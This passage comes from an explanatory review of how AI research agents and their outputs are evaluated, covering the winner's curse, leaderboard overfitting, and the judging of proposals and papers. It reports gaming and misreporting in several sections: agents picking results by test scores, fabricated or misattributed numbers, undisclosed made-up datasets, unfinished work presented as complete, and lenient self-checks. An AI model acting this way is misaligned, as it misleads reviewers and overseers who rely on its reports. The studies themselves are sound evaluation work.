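With a step of 1 point and a posted best of 80, a submission that scores 80.7 gets the reply 80, and one that scores 81.4 gets 81. The posted score can rise only about 100 times between 0 and 100, and every other submission gets the old score again. Few sequences of replies are therefore possible, so an argument like the one for fixed candidates applies again. With a suitable step, the error grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n, far more slowly than the square root of k.

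Under a deliberate attack, the standard leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on real submissions to a contest hosted by the website Kaggle. The resulting ranking was close to Kaggle's, though there had been little overfitting in this contest.

The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. A search loop that chooses parents by score would lose a lot of guidance, because every candidate that doesn't clearly beat the record gets the same reply. The protection also weakens when one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a data requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Separate islands in a search, each with its own Ladder, would presumably cause the same problem if they exchanged programs.

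### AlphaEvolve's search for Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes meant to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. One run generated about 2,500 designs and scored each by a weighted error rate on validation data, the data used to guide the search. The final design had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the kind of probe the search started from.

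That is a real improvement, but smaller than the one in the validation scores. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early drop in the validation error came from "climbing randomness". Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and some seeds happen to do better on the chosen measure. They reduced the noise by having the evaluator run several seeds.

The winner's curse may not explain the whole shortfall. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different from the validation data, for example by adding extremely long prompts, so some designs may have scored lower because the task had changed.

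Their experiment with seeds alone shows the effect of selection more clearly. For each design, they trained 100 probes that differed only in the seed and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Its test error was lower than that of the probe in the middle of the validation ranking, by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 0.3 for the median design. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had picked. Choosing by a noisy score therefore helped, but much less than choosing by a perfect measurement would have.

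### Research agents on MLE-bench

MLE-bench is a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions in which agents build machine-learning models and earn medals by the standards of the original contests. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents for 24 hours on 22 of these competitions. The agents saw only validation scores, which they computed from the training data. For one widely used agent, AIDE, the medal rate implied by those scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while the rate on the real test data levelled off and dipped slightly.

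Toledo and colleagues then tested where the loss occurred. When they left the search unchanged but picked the final program by its test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. For the two agents with more elaborate search methods, also using test scores during the search brought no further gain, so almost all of their loss came from the final choice. Their searches had already found better programs than the ones the agents submitted. Better selection could recover at most 9 to 13 points, because the same test scores decide the medals and choosing by them also favors programs that were lucky on the test.

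*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, first reproduced the decline with agents that chose their own data splits and reported their own scores. The researchers then split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for the final choice. The agents could not see the answers in the last two parts, and a separate program did the scoring. With this evaluation, the agent placed above an average of 71.8% of human entrants across 30 competitions after 24 hours, and 76.0% after 72 hours. Without it, the averages were 56.8% and 56.3%.

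Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, caused the earlier decline. One reason to expect this is that when each candidate is scored on its own split, a lucky split can make a worse program outscore a better one. Candidates scored on the same items share much of their luck, which cancels out when the search compares them. But the new evaluation also ruled out self-reported scores, and the old one had let through bugs that produced perfect validation results, so the comparison doesn't show how much lucky splits contributed.

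Hambardzumyan and colleagues have stronger evidence against memorisation. Choosing the final program on the reused 10% worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%, and performance kept improving for three days. This may not hold for longer searches. A single agent working in sequence gets through only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on the heaviest of these tasks, so it uses the test data far less often than a search with thousands of candidates. They expect that true overfitting could appear with more computing power.

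### When only the best run is reported

The winner's curse affects published papers when a system runs several experiments and writes up the one with the best test result. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist do this. They gave each system's selection step five completed experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test results and left the rest unchanged, so that the experiment with the best validation score now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test results would have kept making the same choices.

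| Share of 200 trials in which the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment with the best validation score | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The experiment with the worst validation score | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems relied partly on test results, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. A separate experiment checked whether they trained their models on the test data, and neither did, so a reader who looked only for that familiar error would have found nothing wrong. If five runs are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, reporting the best score overstates quality by about 2.3 points on average. Readers can correct for this only if the paper gives the number of runs.

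Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to detect such selection in a set of projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code. The experiments cover two systems from 2025, and later systems may handle test results differently.

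### Telling overfitting from a reward hack

A suspiciously high score may come from overfitting or from a reward hack, which need different fixes. The first check is to run the winner on fresh data of the same kind with the same evaluator. An overfitted score should fall, but a hacked score may hold, as it did for the cache programs. The second check therefore needs a different evaluator or a person who inspects what the program does.

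| Fresh data, same evaluator | Different evaluator or inspection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score holds | Finds the intended task done | The quality is real |
| Score falls | Finds the task done, but less well than the first score implied | Overfitting |
| Score holds | Finds the task not done | A reward hack |
| Score falls | Finds the task not done | A hack tied to particular test items, such as stored answers |

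The winner's score normally falls on fresh data, and the expected size of the fall can be estimated by putting a random sample of ordinary candidates through the same test. The correlation between their old and new scores estimates the shrinkage factor, which was 0.2 in the parcel example. If the winner falls much further than this factor predicts, it has probably benefited from repeated use of the old data, or the new data differ in kind. If the winner disappoints and the search uses the new scores to pick a replacement, the replacement needs another test on data that weren't used to select it.

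Fresh data can also fail to correct the winner's curse when the score is predicted rather than observed. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies decision rules whose benefits analysts estimate with a statistical model because nobody has observed the new decisions' outcomes. It shows that large false benefits can appear even when the model is accurate and analysts choose and evaluate the rule on separate data. A search that scores candidates with a fitted model could face the same problem, and measuring real outcomes for the winner would then be the safer check.

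## Judging an idea before it is carried out

A research proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, so a rating of it is a forecast. The rater has to guess whether the method will work and how much the result would matter if it did. For a proposal that succeeds with probability p,

expected value = p · (value if it works) + (1 − p) · (value if it fails)

Suppose proposal A would be worth 8 out of 10 if it worked but has only a 10% chance of working, while proposal B would be worth 6 and has a 60% chance. If a failed project is worth 2, the expected values are 2.6 for A and 4.4 for B, but a rater who assumes success will put A first. A group at Stanford University tested how accurate such forecasts are by collecting ratings of ideas and then having researchers carry out some of the ideas.

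### Ratings before any experiment

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both, but none reviewed their own idea. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as factuality, coding and social bias.

An agent built on the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the AI ideas. For each topic, the agent retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Reviewers saw 49 human ideas, 49 of the agent's top-ranked ideas, and 49 that Si had picked by hand from the agent's output. The humans and the agent filled in the same template, and a language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried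 to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

In 298 blind reviews, the AI ideas scored higher for novelty than the human ones, by a margin that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. They also seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to settle that. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since each writer had ten days to produce one for $300.

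### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each named some preferred topics and received an idea at random, without knowing its source. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

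| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores also fell significantly more on every measure. It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their early lead than that the human ideas overtook them. With each idea counted as one data point, no difference between the two groups after execution is significant. When Si and colleagues counted each review separately, the human ideas were significantly ahead on everything except novelty, but this overstates the evidence because the four or five reviews of a project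 all reflect the same strengths and faults.

From proposal to finished paper, the overall score fell by 0.63 for human ideas and by 1.98 for AI ideas. Reviewers may well be stricter with finished papers than with proposals, but that would lower the scores of both groups and would not alone explain the larger drop for AI ideas.

The reviewers' comments suggest that many had rated the proposals as if the methods would work. One early reviewer predicted a solid paper but said this was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once there were results, nearly all reviewers took them into account, and they also noticed high computing costs and missing comparisons with rival methods. Some problems appeared only when somebody tried to do the work, such as one AI proposal's call for a dataset that does not exist. Six AI proposals relied on people to judge a model's answers, but the researchers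 used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six proposals did not change the conclusions.

The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment adds nothing to the earlier literature. Perhaps a vague proposal sounds newer than the specific method it turns into.

Scores given before execution also poorly predicted scores given afterwards. For AI ideas, the correlation between the two was −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 for the overall score. For human ideas, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. However, with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance. The data therefore make a strong link between early and late scores unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

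These findings cover only ideas about prompting methods, generated by a model from mid-2024. The drop in quality between proposal and result may be smaller for later models, and it may differ in other fields.

### Whether a rater would give the same score twice

A second rating of an idea can differ from the first even when no experiment is run in between. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea based on a recent paper in the rater's field. The raters did not know in advance that the human-written idea would be the same in both rounds. They gave each idea nine scores, producing 7,938 ratings in total.

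The average overall score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be chance. There is better evidence that individual raters were inconsistent. Test-retest reliability is 1 when everyone repeats their first score exactly and 0 when the two scores have nothing in common, and here it was 0.59. The typical error in a single score was 1.585 points. Two scores by the same person for the same idea can therefore differ by as much as

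1.96 · √2 · 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

before the difference is larger than noise would normally produce.

Averaging over many raters reduces this noise, but a system trained to match single ratings is limited in how well it can predict them. Even a program that perfectly predicted each rater's settled opinion would have a correlation of only about √0.59, or 0.77, with the scores they actually gave. A program that did better on its training ratings would be fitting noise, a form of overfitting to the metric in which the evaluators are people.

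Ratings from different dates are also hard to compare. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM judge to the ratings and used it to choose six new ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100. The new sets scored 0.29 points higher, but the idea repeated from the first round rose by more than that, even though it hadn't changed. After they subtracted each rater's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

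Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning were transient. That goes somewhat beyond the data, because the interval still allows a real gain of 0.29, and the correction depends on one noisy pair of scores per rater. Either way, their advice to include some unchanged ideas in every round is sound, because it helps distinguish a change in how raters score from an improvement in the system. The human ideas played a similar role in the Stanford comparison, because any general shift in standards would have affected both groups.

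### How often experts agree with one another

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal received separate scores from four of them, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

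Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched those of the other pair of researchers 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark only from pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, for which that researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

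Other experts would agree with an estimated 77% of these answers. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures apply to pairs chosen for being clear-cut and would be lower for proposals in general.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert answer on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The other models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Doing well on those tests evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment of proposals.

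The set-up explains part of the models' poor performance. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done worse than guessing on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Baig and colleagues had told both the human raters and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations often relied on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The humans also had the advantage of having discussed the proposals with a colleague. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the humans or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

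Experts who agree can still be wrong, because they can share a mistaken expectation. Recordings of the discussions help explain why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, they made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work, which only an experiment can settle. In another 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, which even an experiment may not settle.

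Models look much better when they are scored on experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the problems were fixed in advance, so the test did not measure the separate skill of choosing one, and the model saw the result of each experiment before planning the next. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

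### Scoring ideas against later publications

Carrying out every idea is too expensive, but other researchers may later publish similar work. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) uses that work to score ideas without a panel of raters. It lets the idea generator search only literature published before a cutoff date, then matches the ideas with papers from the following 30 months. Each idea's score depends on the matching papers' citations and the conferences or journals that accepted them.

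Across ten topics in AI, Jiang compared an idea generator that retrieves earlier papers with one that does not. An LLM judge found no significant difference between them, but the ideas from the generator with retrieval scored 2.5 times as high on HindSight. HindSight scores were also negatively correlated (−0.29) with the LLM judge's novelty scores. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research.

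The method has advantages: it is inexpensive to repeat, it can score thousands of ideas, and the people who accepted or cited the later papers did not know they were taking part in a test. But an excellent idea that nobody pursued within 30 months looks the same as a bad one. If ten laboratories are about to take a certain next step, while a better idea needs an instrument that nobody will build for five years, HindSight rewards the predictable step and gives no credit to the better idea. This offers another explanation for the negative correlation, because the more unusual an idea is, the less likely somebody else is to publish it soon. It may also explain part of the advantage of retrieval, because a system that reads recent papers can better guess what their authors will do next.

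Restricting the search to old papers also does not remove what the language model learned in training, so a model trained after the cutoff may recall the later papers. Setting the cutoff after the model's training data ends avoids this, but the score then arrives 30 months later, when few people still use the model. Testing for recall is also difficult. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that it listed a paper from December 2025 as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released two months earlier.

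A shorter window reduces the wait. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison is useful for measuring how well a model anticipates a field, but it penalises good proposals that depart from what the field went on to do.

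Citations are a doubtful measure of quality. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citation speed was itself a flawed measure.

### Whether early ratings can discard the worst ideas

The weak correlations in the Stanford execution study may understate how well early ratings predict later quality, because participants worked only on ideas that had already passed some selection. The human ideas came from published researchers, and the AI ideas were the best few from thousands. Such selection weakens the correlation found in the full pool. If ratings and later quality have a correlation of 0.5 across all ideas, and both are normally distributed, the correlation among the top-rated tenth is only about 0.23. The effect was probably smaller in the Stanford study,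 because the ideas were not selected using the reviewers' own ratings.

There is some direct evidence that a rating can separate strong proposals from weak ones. To test the agent's ranking method, Si and colleagues took 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and rewrote them as proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper over the rejected one in 71.4% of pairs. After five rounds of comparisons, the top ten papers had an average review score of 6.42, compared with 4.69 for the bottom ten.

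These numbers are probably too favourable. A proposal rewritten from a finished paper describes a method that its authors had already tested and adjusted. Si and colleagues also chose five rounds because that setting produced the widest gap of the six they tried, and selecting the largest result tends to overstate the effect. The other gaps ranged from 0.56 to 1.30 points. The safety proposals provide weaker support. Among confident judgments after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when the two scores were at least two points apart, but that comparison uses fewer than 20 pairs and measures agreement, not later success.

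Even a weak rating can make a useful filter. If its correlation with later quality is ρ, and both follow bell curves, the share of the better half of ideas that survives when the lower-rated half is discarded is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Suppose a filter scores 200 ideas and keeps the top half. If its scores correlate with the ideas' actual quality at ρ = 0.3, it would keep about 60 of the better 100 ideas and 40 of the worse 100. Such a filter is useful when ideas are easy to generate and each test takes a hundred hours, but it is a poor choice when the aim is to find a single exceptional idea, because it could easily discard that idea.

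A person or program can reject some of the worst proposals without any judgment of taste, by checking whether the dataset exists, whether the budget covers the experiment and whether somebody has already published the method. If a language model does the last check, its verdict needs checking too. For all other proposals, the only way to learn how good a filter's rejected ideas are is to carry out a random sample of them. The Stanford group did not do this, so the second study cannot show how many good ideas the agent's ranking discarded.

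## Judging a finished paper

Raters of a proposal have to guess whether the idea will work. A finished paper should show whether it does, if the paper accurately describes what the researcher or system did. An automated system's paper may be inaccurate because a language model writes it at the end of a long run, using plans, notes and result files that may disagree with one another.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, show how such disagreements arise. In one of their four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper automatically, the plan was to combine two published methods. The coding agent hit time limits with 1% of the training steps complete and rewrote the program to use a simpler standard method. The attempt failed, but a paper based on the plan would have described a method that nobody had run.

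Readers can't detect some omissions from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes made up datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without disclosing this in the paper. They also tested how well a language model could detect four kinds of fault, including selective reporting. Its accuracy was 53.7% with the papers alone and 81.5% with the logs and code as well.

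Human authors leave out failed experiments too, and *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) points out that strong writing can compensate for weak evidence. An agent can at least save every file it produces, so reviewers can compare those files with the paper. But a full check takes a lot of work, because somebody has to rebuild the software environment, run the code and often debug it by hand.

### Peer review

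Lu and colleagues submitted three papers generated by their system, The AI Scientist, to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The team then withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any AI-generated paper.

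The result showed that a paper with no human editing could pass blind review, but it is much weaker evidence of how good the system's papers usually are. The team had picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, and checked that the code ran and implemented the idea. If three average submissions each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, the workshop's overall rate, the chance of at least one getting in would be 97% (1 − 0.3³).

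*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that peer review is a weak test even at selective conferences. Reviewers are hurried, often work outside their speciality and don't have to check every technical detail. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The developer of an AI system can also submit many papers and announce only the ones accepted.

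Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research done mostly by AI, accepted 48 of 314 submissions, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*. One of the 48 was the only paper that Trehan and Chopra's four attempts produced. It passed a code audit and received a 4, a borderline accept, from the human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers. The third AI reviewer gave it a 6 and found no significant weaknesses, although the others criticised its narrow scope. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, said the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

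### AI reviewers with and without the code

The Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist looks about as accurate as a human reviewer. Lu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy against conference decisions, averaging the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected. On papers from 2025 the program scored 66%, the same as human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

The human reviewers and the program have equal averages but make opposite errors. The human reviewers accepted 17% of the bad papers and rejected 52% of the good ones, while the program accepted 52% of the bad and rejected 17% of the good. This difference matters when most papers are weak. If 10% of a system's papers deserve acceptance, about 24% of the papers a human reviewer accepts would deserve it, compared with only 15% of those the program accepts.

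*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, an experiment that tested what changes when AI reviewers can see a paper's code and logs. Three coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, producing 117 papers at about $9 each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that sees only the manuscript, scored every paper from 0 to 10. Then all three agents reviewed every paper along with its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand.

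| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers whose results or settings contradict the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

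Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked competitive. The same tool gave an average of 5.59 to human papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to those it had rejected. That 0.25-point gap is small compared with the spread of the scores. If the scores follow bell curves, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Human reviewers' scores for the two groups differed by 1.52 points on average, but this comparison favours the humans because ICLR used their scores to decide which papers to accept.

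The lower scores in the second row don't isolate the effect of seeing the code, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. Comparing topics is more informative. When the reviewer saw only the manuscript, Codex and Kimi Code scored higher on topics that need graphics processors than on other topics. When reviewers also saw the files, both scored lower on the topics that need graphics processors, although the difference for Codex was only 0.03 points. Stricter reviewing alone would not have reversed the order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that papers on these topics look more polished but their experiments are harder to run correctly.

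The last four rows of the table come from the manual inspection, which found three failure modes. Fabricated results include false references and any number or setting that contradicts the files. Underpowered experiments are too small to support a conclusion, for instance because they use one small dataset or a single random seed. A plan/execution mismatch means that the agent never ran a comparison or experiment included in the plan. Codex had the fewest fabrications, but it often presented its work as a pilot study, which is honest and yet provides little evidence. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

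### Rubrics written by scientists

A paper can sway a reviewer who decides what matters while reading it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore had scientists set the conditions for judging a paper beforehand. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own computational papers, in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. To their knowledge, nobody had published any of them. One asks how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer becomes useless. About half are open questions like this one, and the agent must work out which experiment would answer them.

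Claude Opus 5 turned each proposal into a task description and a rubric, a list of specific questions about the submission. The scientists then corrected these drafts, making 112 edits in all. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a description that stated every condition in the rubric. It had internet access and no time limit, and could return to its work for up to five rounds. It had to submit a paper, code and logs, which the grader checked against three conditions:

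- **Integrity:** the submission contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, and its numbers can be traced to the logs.
- **Completeness:** it includes all the required material, such as a plan dated before the evaluation and a log for every training run.
- **Sufficiency:** it meets the scientist's conditions for a successful follow-up.

Under strict grading, a submission must pass every criterion for all three conditions: integrity, completeness and sufficiency. Nine agents produced 135 submissions, and none met this standard. The integrity condition was failed by 114 of them. GPT-6 Astra passed integrity on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none was sufficient.

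| Papers out of 15 | Integrity, all criteria | Integrity, at least 90% | Completeness, at least 90% | Sufficiency, at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the all-or-nothing rule. Counts in *Beyond fabrication*, a follow-up study by Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), imply that an average submission was judged on about 18 integrity criteria and 61 others. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of its integrity criteria. If passes were independent, it would pass all 18 on about 67% of papers, close to the actual 73%. It passed 83.6% of the other criteria, so its chance of passing all 61 would be about 1 in 50,000. An agent that nearly succeeds can therefore score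 zero, just like one that is far off, but the 90% columns can show the difference between them.

Among the submissions that failed on integrity, 90 had papers that didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Of all 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, which is partly a paperwork problem, but 83 also missed the scientific targets.

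Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then used the same schedule to check for missing runs. The check reported that all 41 runs were complete.

### How far to trust the grader

The grader was a language model, GPT-6 Astra. It assessed every submission four times, and a submission met a criterion if it passed in at least three of the four assessments. To test the grader, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read three anonymous AI papers on their own topic, then compared the scientists' criticisms with the grader's verdicts.

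| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Grader agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the follow-up's goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The grader is therefore much better at checking the listed conditions than at judging scientific merit. It gave one paper credit for comparing its method with earlier ones, but the scientist objected that the comparisons did not explain why the new method was designed as it was. Because the test starts from faults that the scientists had found, it measures how many of these the grader caught, but not how often the grader failed work that a scientist would have accepted.

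GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers, which scored best. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same rubric. Under Claude's grading, papers by OpenAI's models failed an average of 1.3% of the integrity criteria, compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's models and 23.9% for open-weight models. Under GPT-6 Astra's grading, the figures were 3.5%, 16.7% and 27.6%. Papers by OpenAI's models still did best under a competitor's grader, so self-preference is unlikely to explain their lead.

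The number of passes is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. The figure of 114 failures therefore depends partly on which model graded the papers, and nobody has established whose grades are closer to an expert's.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A paper that fails on integrity may contain invented numbers or real ones attached to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand to find out which is more common. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source. After they corrected for how they had drawn the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed.

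In one paper, the accuracy reported for the proposed method was actually the baseline's. Others reported the result of a single run as an average over several, or gave a measurement whose only match in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. Searching the files for a reported number is a poor test of whether it is supported, because this accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

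Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares context. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then scores each match by

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|)

Here C is the set of words around the number in the paper, E is the set of words that label the entry, and the bars denote the number of words in a set. If C has nine words, E has four and they share three, the union has ten words and s = 3/√90, or about 0.32. The checker repeats the search for ten slightly altered numbers, such as 0.4585 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the original number if its best score is at least 0.12 and none of the altered numbers scores as high.

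The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were correctly attributed. But it certified only about a third of all the correctly attributed numbers, and on a fresh sample 19 of the 31 it left uncertified were also correct. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look more closely, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised almost all the correct numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7.

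Across 99 submissions, the checker certified on average 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for every other agent. The official grader rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the checker certified just 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, possibly because the grader examined only a few headline numbers per paper.

These findings show where numbers came from, but not why some were misattributed. An agent that reports its best run as an average has misattributed a real number, whether through carelessness or to make the result look better. The findings also cover only numbers, so they don't explain the 68 submissions that presented unfinished work as complete. ResearchArena counted any contradiction between paper and files as fabrication, so its figures may include many misattributions.

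### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders know the subject in detail because they have already spent months on the same problem.

This test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The second paper's was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments.

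On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the personality paper 2 and the detector paper 1, both clear rejections. Out of 4, the two papers received 2 and 1 for quality, 1 and 2 for clarity, 2 and 2 for significance, and 3 and 2 for originality. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and by the hundreds of hours of computing that the agents had managed without trouble. They also found the initial hypotheses similar to their own. Kirgis and colleagues traced what went wrong afterwards to five failure modes:

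1. **Poor judgment of the standard required.** The agents relied on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
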